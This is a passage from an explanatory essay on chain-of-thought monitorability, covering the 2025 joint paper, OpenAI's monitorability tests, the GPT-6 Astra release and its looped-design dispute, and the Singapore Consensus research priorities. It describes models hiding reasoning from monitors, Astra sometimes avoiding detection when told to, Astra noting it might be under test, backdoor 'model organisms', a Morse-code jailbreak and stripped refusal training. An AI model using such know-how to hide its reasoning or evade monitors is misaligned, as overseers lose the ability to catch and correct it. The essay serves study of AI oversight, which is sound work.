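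Shah considered most of this beside the point because he cared about the argument from necessity. He would still want to study chains of thought that a developer had trained to look harmless, though he would be less hopeful. Korbak answered similarly in his talk. He thought people overstate the problem because researchers mostly test tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought, where the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. He cited research from METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that the text becomes more faithful as tasks get harder.

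The authors also require only that a chain of thought be monitorable, which is a lower standard than the faithfulness assumed in the objection. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if someone reading it can detect misbehaviour. It can leave out most of the computation and still reveal a plan to steal data. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise treats monitorability as a more concrete target than faithfulness.

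This answer is good but partial. When a model needs to write to complete a task, something it uses will be in the text, but not necessarily the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write down the harmless half of a plan and keep the rest in its layers. The answer also gets weaker as models become able to do more tasks without writing. By October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) noted that the newest models' progress in doing so was already casting doubt on the future of the method. The paper distinguishes cases where the text lacks the necessary information from cases where the text is unreadable or the monitor misreads it. Missing information is the worst of these problems because a better monitor can't recover it.

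### What the authors wanted researchers to find out

The paper is also a research agenda, with six main questions:

- How should people measure monitorability?
- When is it good enough to rely on?
- Which kinds of training damage it, and how much of each is safe?
- Can models hide their reasoning on purpose?
- Which new designs reduce it, and can a hybrid design keep some of the reasoning readable?
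- How can developers build better monitors?

The paper gives the most space to ways of measuring how well chains of thought can be monitored. Another language model can grade how clear and coherent the text is. Researchers can also test how much a model can do without writing anything, which shows how far the argument that models need to write out their reasoning still applies. They can also alter the text and see whether the answer changes. If a model writes that a train takes three hours, and the final answer stays the same after a researcher changes this to five, the model probably wasn't using that sentence. The most direct method is to give a model a chance to misbehave in a realistic setting and count how often the monitor catches it.

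These measures can give conflicting results. A model that writes clear reasoning but doesn't use it to reach its answer would do well on readability and badly on tests in which researchers alter the text. Korbak and colleagues therefore wanted several kinds of test and didn't choose among them.

Thomas Kwa, commenting on LessWrong, predicted that within a couple of years developers would no longer be able to argue that their models were too weak to do great harm. To decide when to rely on monitoring, they would then need to know how difficult a task a model could carry out without a monitor noticing. Korbak and colleagues suggested finding out by having a team try to defeat the monitor. They also wanted to know whether models could hide harmful reasoning without being trained against a monitor, for example after reading in a prompt that someone was watching.

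"Chain of Thought Monitorability" proposed improving monitors by building them from reasoning models, letting them question the agent, and training them against an agent that tries to hide what it is doing.

### The three requests to developers

The requests to developers were more specific than anything in the extinction statement. They rely on the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

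| Request | Qualification in the text | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Develop effective tests of monitorability | The wider research community shares the job | Whether the developer has published any tests |
| Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards | Applies once credible tests exist, and lapses if they prove to lack safety value for the developer's purposes | Whether a system card includes them |
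| Use the scores in decisions about training and release | Developers "should consider" the scores along with other evidence | Little, unless the developer explains its decision |

Judged by the four questions about influence, the request to publish is the best of the three. Its weakness is that a developer could claim that no credible test existed yet. The third request is nearly impossible to violate, because a developer that looked at a bad score and released the model anyway would still have complied.

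Korbak and colleagues gave three examples of how to use the scores. A developer considering a design without readable reasoning might use them to decide whether to go ahead, and explain the decision in the system card if it released the model. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. If training the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might reasonably accept the loss.

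"Chain of Thought Monitorability" makes no recommendation on whether to show users the full chain of thought. Users could spot and report problems, but a company that publishes its model's reasoning risks embarrassment and lawsuits, and might respond by training the reasoning to look safe. One LessWrong reader suggested having a small model write a tidy summary for users, so that the original reasoning could be left unchanged.

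There were good reasons for the cautious wording. In July 2025 there was no accepted test of monitorability, so a promise to publish the results would have meant little. Nobody knew what score would be good enough either. The authors also weren't sure that preserving readable reasoning was always the right choice. They thought it plausible, though far from clear, that developers could make models much safer by training the reasoning itself, and a firm promise never to do so might rule out a better method. Mild wording must also have made it easier for people at rival companies to put their names on the paper, though the authors don't give this as a reason.

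Developers took up parts of the advice. OpenAI ran the tests reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, and the Frontier Model Forum cited the 2025 paper in an industry brief, *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

### Would a firm rule have lasted?

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, praised Korbak and colleagues on LessWrong for asking developers to weigh the harm to safety from training a model's chain of thought, instead of asking them to promise never to do it. He argued that such a promise would not last, because companies come under strong pressure to break a safety rule that researchers have set if breaking it makes models more capable or poses no serious and immediate danger.

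Hilton's evidence was a recent change of opinion. A few years earlier, many safety researchers had wanted developers to reward a model for each sound step of its reasoning, which he called process-based training. They distrusted outcome-based training, which rewards only the result, because it might produce strategies that nobody could understand. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers at OpenAI recommended rewarding the steps partly because this "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". Outcome-based training then produced better models, and the earlier preference faded. By 2025 many of the same people saw training the reasoning directly as a threat. Baker, Schulman and Sutskever co-wrote the 2023 paper. Two years later, Baker was a senior author of the monitorability paper, and the other two endorsed it.

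Shah disputed the history. He recalled that many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, because it left the chain of thought alone. He thought that perhaps five to ten people out of thousands at Google DeepMind had favoured process-based training on safety grounds. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembered it much as Shah did. Some safety researchers had opposed training on the chain of thought, but there was never as much agreement behind them as there was behind the 2025 paper.

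Hilton's example is therefore weaker than it appears, since companies can't abandon a rule that few people had adopted. But his prediction doesn't depend on the example, and Shah said he roughly agreed with Hilton's conclusions. Developers gave up little by keeping reasoning readable in 2025, because the best models happened to produce readable reasoning anyway. If a design without it became much more capable, developers would be in the second version of the two-developer example, and a promise by researchers would probably not stop them from switching.

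Kokotajlo was more hopeful about what the paper could do in the meantime. He expected companies to move by default towards designs that don't reason in text, or to train chains of thought to look nice. He wrote that the paper had just created common knowledge of the dangers of doing so, which might prevent or at least delay the change. He admitted that "it doesn't commit anyone to anything, but it's a start". A developer that kept its models readable could now be more confident that senior people at its rivals understood why. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind author, similarly called readable reasoning "so convenient" and also "very fragile" in an interview with Robert Wiblin.

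Hilton and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Common knowledge can protect the practice while developers give up little to maintain it, and Hilton was writing about what happens when they have to give up a lot. They differ on whether to defend a commitment that will probably fail. Hilton advised researchers to consider this risk before choosing a commitment, and to allow for careful changes to it as the technology changes. Kokotajlo thought such commitments were worth defending anyway, unless that got in the way of a better strategy, and compared the approach to a "fighting retreat". Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another commenter, added that even delaying the failure would be very valuable if the delay lasted until AI could safely do much of the safety research.

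## What developers did after the monitorability paper

Five months after the joint paper came out, OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability. In September 2026, it found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier ones, but released it anyway. By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all reporting some kind of monitorability results.

### Building the tests

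In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, which run in 24 different environments. In each one, a model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question may concern misbehaviour, such as cheating, or something innocent, such as whether the model relied on a hint. There are three types of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
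- A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that needs a particular theorem. Experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can check some property of the result for themselves, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

The suite's main score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates: the share of misbehaviour cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour cases and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, which makes it good for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms a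 company would have to deal with. The monitor in the earlier example, where fewer than one alarm in 500 was real, would also score 0.855.

OpenAI found most of the reasoning models it tested fairly easy to monitor. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at what the model did, and better still when the model reasoned for longer. However, monitors did very badly on a test of whether models adjust their judgments to please the user. OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and saw no serious loss of monitorability in either. It warned that two runs were not many and that much bigger ones might turn out differently.

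In the experiment with the most practical use, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest using about a hundred times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. It found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be easier to monitor, but slightly less capable, and it would need more computing power to run. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax", a term IAPS had already used, and wrote that developers might have to accept them in order to use powerful models safely. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, the results gave developers some idea of how much capability and computing power they might give up if they followed the joint paper's third request, which was to use monitorability scores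 in decisions.

OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". These helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The model's reasoning about the question was more useful to the monitor than its reply, which supports the view in the joint paper that a model's reasoning is more informative than its answers.

An open release of the suite followed in April 2026. The suite still has a weakness that will get worse as models improve, because its outcome tests for misbehaviour need a model that sometimes misbehaves. If the model almost never does, a monitor has little to catch, and the tests show little about what would happen if it did something seriously wrong.

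### Publishing the results

Developers soon began to cover monitorability in their system cards. In his November 2025 talk, Korbak was already pleased to see OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, was the first regular release to come with a comparison of monitors that could read the model's reasoning and monitors that couldn't. OpenAI has published similar comparisons for later models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

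Davies and Bearman (2026) provide the fullest check on this reporting in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit that covers the three companies up to mid-October. They treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each dependent on the ones before. The model must need its written reasoning, people must be able to read that reasoning, it must reflect what the model is doing, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the reasoning must add to what the monitor could learn from actions alone. They chose an indicator for each condition from 21 candidates.

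| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and design | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the computation | Partial | Partial | Partial |
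| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | Full | Full | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible, because every indicator has been reported by at least one developer. That conclusion is generous, since four of the five have been reported only in part. A "partial" mark can mean that a developer used a single kind of test, gave only a summary, or put the results in a research paper instead of a system card. Google DeepMind, for example, has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't systematically report it in its safety reports.

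The results are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind rates readability the way Davies and Bearman propose, while the other two define and measure it differently. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent organisation, to redo the audit with better access. They chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly to make it harder for developers to train for them. That makes sense for a young field, but it lets each company choose the test on which its model looks best.

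The joint paper asked developers to include monitorability results, methods and limitations in their system cards once credible tests existed. All three companies have published results, and in the EU the code of practice also obliges its signatories to report on their models to regulators (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). The companies have therefore largely met the request, though readers still can't tell from the reports which company's models are easiest to monitor.

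### What the industry body added and softened

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body, published an *Issue Brief* that cites the joint paper and recommends four norms for the industry. Two of the norms go beyond what the researchers had asked for in July 2025, but the brief's wording on publication is weaker than theirs.

| Subject | Joint paper, July 2025 | Forum brief, January 2026 |
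|---|---|---|
| Tests | Develop effective tests | Develop and publish standardised tests |
| Publication | Put results, methods and limitations in system cards once credible tests exist | Report results "as appropriate" once standard tests exist |
| Decisions | Consider the scores, with other evidence, in training and release | Use the scores to guide choices of algorithms, data and design |
| Training the reasoning | Weigh any gain in safety against the loss of monitorability | All else equal, don't train it to "look nice" |
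| New designs | Take the scores into account and explain the choice in the system card | All else equal, prefer designs that have to write out long reasoning |
| Showing it to users | No recommendation | No recommendation to publish, so that companies have less reason to tidy it up |

The brief's change from "credible" to "standard" tests matters because one company can produce a credible test alone, but a standard one needs agreement. Davies and Bearman still found no standard benchmark in October 2026, so a Forum member could say it was not yet time to report. The brief also drops the request to publish methods and limitations.

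The preferences on training and design go further than Korbak and colleagues, who had described both dangers without recommending a general rule. The Forum, the developers' own organisation, said which way a company should lean. But the condition "all else equal" weakens these preferences considerably, because developers consider less readable designs when those designs are cheaper or more capable. The Forum adds that other considerations may override its arguments, for example if research shows that training a model's reasoning directly is safer overall.

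The brief tells the companies to treat monitorability as "a key safety feature". It suggests, for example, turning down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read, which is an easy choice.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fall in monitorability among the seven most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details, comparing Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the December suite.

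A monitor that could read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that could read everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice. The main reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter, sometimes empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the gap closed for the longer ones, though it remained in a couple of tests.

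Comparing chains of equal length helps explain the fall, but it makes Astra look better than it should, because users choose a model's effort level, not how many words it writes. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because in some tests Astra's final answers included more about what had influenced them. OpenAI traced other parts to faults in the tests. If monitors learn less from the reasoning and more from actions, the uplift that Davies and Bearman want developers to report gets smaller, and they suggest then reconsidering how much effort to put into preserving chains of thought. With Astra, though, the monitor that read everything did worse, so better evidence from actions did not make up for weaker evidence from the reasoning.

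The largest changes were in two abilities that could make monitoring less reliable. One is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. The other is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each tested both. When OpenAI prevented the models from writing out their reasoning, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models.

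| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes about half the time. Astra's was more than eight times as long as Sol's. The joint paper's central argument is that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. That may still be correct, but a task now has to be considerably harder before the argument applies.

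Controllability is mainly a warning sign. Following a request about lower-case letters is harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning so precisely might also be able to keep things out of it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to do this, even when they knew that someone was monitoring them. Korbak had used the same weakness in November 2025 as evidence that the habit of revealing things was hard to break, but that evidence was out of date within a year.

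The UK institute warned that some of the mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make its estimate of the time horizon too long. The institute had little time and did not test whether Astra really escapes monitoring, so it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though the style was compressed and more of the phrases were unclear. OpenAI ran tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and the model sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text.

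### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI defended the release by arguing that Astra behaves better than Sol, so a monitor has less to catch. It described a model's alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring all outside use of Astra with tools, which it said takes significant computing power.

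Lower monitorability weakens the evidence for better behaviour, because a model will get fewer flags if it behaves better but also if its misbehaviour is harder to notice. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that at the highest effort setting the model mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or that it wasn't. The better alignment results are probably real, since they come from many kinds of test, but some of them depend on monitoring, so they can't fully make up for weaker monitoring.

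OpenAI didn't know exactly why monitorability had fallen, but it was fairly confident that it had not rewarded or punished the content of the reasoning to any significant extent. It observed that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that this control was closely related to how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning.

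Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the joint paper, gave a broader explanation in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at thinking about and changing their own reasoning.He added that initial training on large amounts of data now makes them much more capable before they write anything down.

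The first of these reasons resembles the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues warned about. The third doesn't fit neatly into any of their four threats. They worried about what developers might do to the chain of thought through training or new designs, and said less about the possibility that models would come to rely on it less.

OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. It didn't say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a later model has crossed it.

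### The dispute over recurrent depth

Days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that such a model passes its calculations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. The calculations in those extra passes never appear in the chain of thought.

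How much this matters depends on the number of passes. If the developer of the 100-layer model in the earlier example runs 25 of those layers five times, the longest chain of steps without writing grows from 100 to 75 + 5 × 25 = 200. With 400 passes, it would be 75 + 400 × 25 = 10,075 steps, and the model could do without writing what previously required about 100 written tokens.

By Pachocki's account, Astra is close to the first of these cases. He wrote on X that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, released in 2023. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI was also quite confident that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later, but Davies and Bearman noted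 in their November report that the company had still not categorically confirmed using a looped design.

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines" in the industry. No written redline existed, since the joint paper had suggested only that developers should consider monitorability before choosing such a design, and the Forum's brief had only stated a preference. Adler's reaction shows that some people had come to treat the two documents as stricter than they were.

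Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that refuses to use them gives up that saving, which is a large monitorability tax. If one company adopts the technique in moderation, its rivals have a reason to adopt it too, and each of them can save more by adding passes. Hilton had predicted in 2025 that safety rules would give way under this sort of pressure.

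If OpenAI is right that the design was not the cause, that is in some ways worse news. A developer can choose whether to loop its layers and later reverse that choice, but a ban on looping won't stop the decline if models become harder to monitor simply because they are more capable. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is correct because they don't have the details of Astra's architecture.

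### Co-authors on both sides

Several of the people arguing about Astra had co-written the 2025 paper. According to TNW, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he called extremely concerning. Pachocki responded to the reports about the design by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

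His fear makes sense in the two-developer example. A false report that a rival has given up on readable reasoning lowers p just as a true one does, so it could do some of the same damage as a real design change.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had hoped in 2025 that the paper would create common knowledge of the dangers, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low so far. He pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He thought the standard would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that he would love frontier developers to commit never to train a large model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. Jasmine Wang, another co-author, called for several companies to commit to avoiding reasoning in a model's internal numbers.

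The co-authors in this exchange all wanted to keep models monitorable, and those who discussed coordination favoured it. They disagreed mainly about how much alarm a small amount of looping justified and how far to trust OpenAI's account of it.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not co-write the paper, objected that readable reasoning was bound to fail eventually and that "coordinating everyone around a technique this brittle" was a terrible safety strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break something useful before anyone had a replacement. Shavit has the stronger argument, provided that the agreement allows for a replacement later. But Achiam is right that a company shouldn't be reassured for long by a method that its own chief scientist describes as fading.

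### What a standard could require

A shared standard could restrict either the design of models or their test results. A design rule might cap the number of steps a model can take without writing text. A developer could apply such a cap before training begins, while it is still easy to change course. But the cap would not address a decline in monitorability that has another cause, as OpenAI believes happened with Astra.

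A rule about results might forbid a company to use any model that can carry out serious sabotage without the company's monitoring system detecting it. This rule would cover every cause of decline in monitorability, and it would let a company switch to a better form of monitoring if one appears. But the company would learn the result only after paying for the training, when many people would want to release the model and have every reason to argue that the test was unfair. The two kinds of rule cover each other's weaknesses fairly well, so it would make sense to adopt both.

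Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, would start with disclosure instead of prohibition. Greenblatt was one of the people who wrote it. Redwood has three requests for AI companies:

- Regularly report how much reasoning their designs allow without written text, with outside verification.
- Regularly share their evidence on monitorability, and let outside experts see the full results, run experiments of their own and publish what they find.
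- Publish a policy that explains which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe, and how they will trade performance against monitorability.

For the first request, Redwood suggests measuring "opaque serial depth", an idea from researchers at Google DeepMind. This is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without producing an intermediate step that people can read. In the example above, it rises from 100 to 200 with five passes and to 10,075 with 400. An outside organisation could verify a company's figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. The company might then not have to hand over the design.

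A second measure in the proposal could help settle arguments like the one about Astra. Redwood would compare models' overall ability with their ability to do tasks without written reasoning, which normally improve together. If a new method improves the second ability by much more than the usual trend predicts, the method is probably allowing more hidden reasoning. If both improve together as usual, general progress is the more likely explanation.

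These requests are much easier to check than those of 2025. They also cover internal models that are at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, so a company couldn't wait until release to reveal a new design. Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies this. But the proposal doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability, so a company could report a steep fall on time, with excellent outside verification, and still release the model.

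Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the joint paper, went somewhat further, according to Davies and Bearman. They think developers that move away from written reasoning should have to show that monitoring doesn't suffer, and they suggest company commitments or possibly regulation to preserve readable designs. Pachocki also wants more than voluntary reporting, and called for "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

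### Did the paper fail?

The Astra release can be read as a sign that the paper failed. The paper aimed to preserve monitorability, but fourteen months later OpenAI, whose chief scientist had co-written it, released a noticeably less monitorable model. The paper had suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI instead released Astra and said it would look for ways to reverse the change in future runs. Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that reputational damage may not be enough to protect monitorability.

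On the other reading, the paper worked. Korbak and colleagues asked for tests and reports, not for anyone to withhold a model, and without these a similar decline might have gone unnoticed outside the company. In 2026 OpenAI published a chapter of results, many of them unflattering, along with figures from a government institute. Researchers could argue about numbers instead of impressions, and US senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model.

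The second reading is closer to what the paper requested, but it leaves out that developers had adopted the practice of publishing test results without also adopting that of explaining their designs. The joint paper had suggested explaining a choice like the looped design in the system card. Instead, people learned about it from a journalist's source, and OpenAI's chapter on monitorability mentions architecture only to say that it isn't the cause of Astra's increased control.

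The best sign that concern about monitorability affected a decision is OpenAI's claim that it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. If that is true, the company gave up some efficiency to preserve monitorability, which is the kind of choice the authors had in mind. Only someone with access to the design could confirm the claim.

### Influence on the developers

The paper's most specific request was that developers publish results, and the three leading developers have mostly done so. They have also developed tests, as the paper asked, but do not share a common one. The third request was to consider monitorability in release decisions. OpenAI clearly did this before it released Astra, since it discussed monitorability at length and added monitoring, but any plausible decision about the release would have met the request.

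Much of this work began before the joint paper. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users in 2024 mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good. The company's March 2025 study of monitoring also came before the joint paper. Pachocki and Baker co-wrote that study, the joint paper and the study behind OpenAI's December tests. OpenAI would probably have built something similar without the joint paper.

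The spread of reporting to Anthropic and Google DeepMind also does not establish that the paper influenced developers, because its three senior authors came from the three companies the audit covers. The companies may report on monitorability because of the paper, or because they employ people who cared enough about the subject to write it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check developers whose staff had no part in the paper.

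Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reported problems with their own models. Anthropic found that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier model. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and it made no spontaneous attempts to obscure it. These reports appeared in September and October 2026, around the same time as Astra's, so no company had to admit a problem alone.

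The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites the paper directly and is the clearest case of the paper's influence on the companies as a group. Journalists also cited it as a standard for judging OpenAI, a use the authors may not have planned. When Astra came out, Gizmodo reminded readers that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers had signed a warning that this way of watching AI agents was "fragile". They had signed in a personal capacity, so the warning did not bind OpenAI.

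## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities for all of technical AI safety, while the monitorability paper covered one safety technique. Researchers at Chinese institutions worked on the Consensus alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singapore's government hosted the two meetings behind it, in April 2025 and May 2026.

### How the 2025 edition came together

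In February 2025 governments met in Paris for an AI summit, following those at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration, and the next summit, in India, was a year away (Euronews, 2025). On 26 April, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held a one-day meeting for scientists as part of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). SCAI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety* announced a gathering of 50 people, but more than 100 came, from 11 countries.

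A planning committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio, and on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI safety institute. Everyone at the conference received the draft and could comment in writing or in person, and the committee revised it over several rounds. The final text came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting, so the participants probably amended the draft more than they reshaped it.

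*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists all its contributors with their employers. Google DeepMind had four contributors, OpenAI and Microsoft two each, and Anthropic and Meta one each. Dan Hendrycks is listed under xAI, which he advised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also had a contributor, though it was missing from the monitorability paper.

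Most of the Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and publicly backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing, and two came from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. None came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei or DeepSeek, which train many of China's best models. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office sent people, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the US federal government. Contributors took part as individuals and no government had to sign, so the meeting could not fail as the Paris summit had.

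### Three areas of research

The Singapore Consensus groups research by when it applies: assessing a system's risks, building the system, and controlling it after deployment. It reuses two questions from the 2015 priorities paper that Russell and Tegmark co-wrote, "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

One problem in risk assessment is how to let outsiders test a model when neither side trusts the other. A developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and testers don't want to reveal their questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. Song and colleagues want secure systems that let outsiders test a model without direct access to it and without the developer learning exactly which tests they ran.

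Another problem is measurement. A test of deception may measure how good a model is at taking tests, and its results may not carry over to ordinary use. Suppose a developer has decided to stop if a model doubles a novice's chance of carrying out some attack. If a study puts the increase at 1.5 times, with a margin of error of 0.2 either way, the developer can continue. If the margin is 0.8, the true figure could be 2.3, and the developer has to stop or guess whether the model has crossed the limit. Testers can also miss a danger. One model gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.

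One hard problem in the second area, building trustworthy systems, is protecting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2025 a few dozen steps of further training on harmful examples often undid this. Song and colleagues also want more work with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make faulty, much as medical researchers give mice a disease. For example, they might build a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, then check whether a safety method can find the fault.

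A third approach is to limit what a system can do. Song and colleagues argue that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task but is neither autonomous nor general. Developers could leave out whichever property a job doesn't need.

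Control after deployment includes switching a system off, which is hard when the system runs in many places or is doing something that can't simply stop, like driving a car. A more difficult problem is how a weaker supervisor can oversee a stronger system. One idea is a chain in which a person supervises a modest AI system, which supervises a better one, and so on. Song and colleagues want researchers to estimate the probability that such a chain works. If a chain has four links, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, the chain works 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. Song and colleagues also want shared records of serious incidents, and ways for websites to verify which AI agent they are dealing with.

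### Why rivals might share safety research

The document's main political argument is that competitors have "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing widely. It relies on a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues about where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety. The standard example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. In AI, Song and colleagues suggest that rivals could share risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which company safety rules work. A country that discovered that a new model could help criminals everywhere might also want to warn the others. But Song and colleagues think methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

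The Singapore Consensus justifies this by saying that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. That is too strong, since a company can win customers when its rival's product fails. But the argument holds when a developer would lose enough from a rival's accident. Suppose that sharing its incident records cuts the chance of a serious accident at a rival from 10% to 4%, and that such an accident would lose the developer an amount L through public alarm or new restrictions on the whole industry. Sharing is then worth 0.06 × L to the developer. If it loses 0.3 by sharing, sharing is worthwhile whenever L is above 5.

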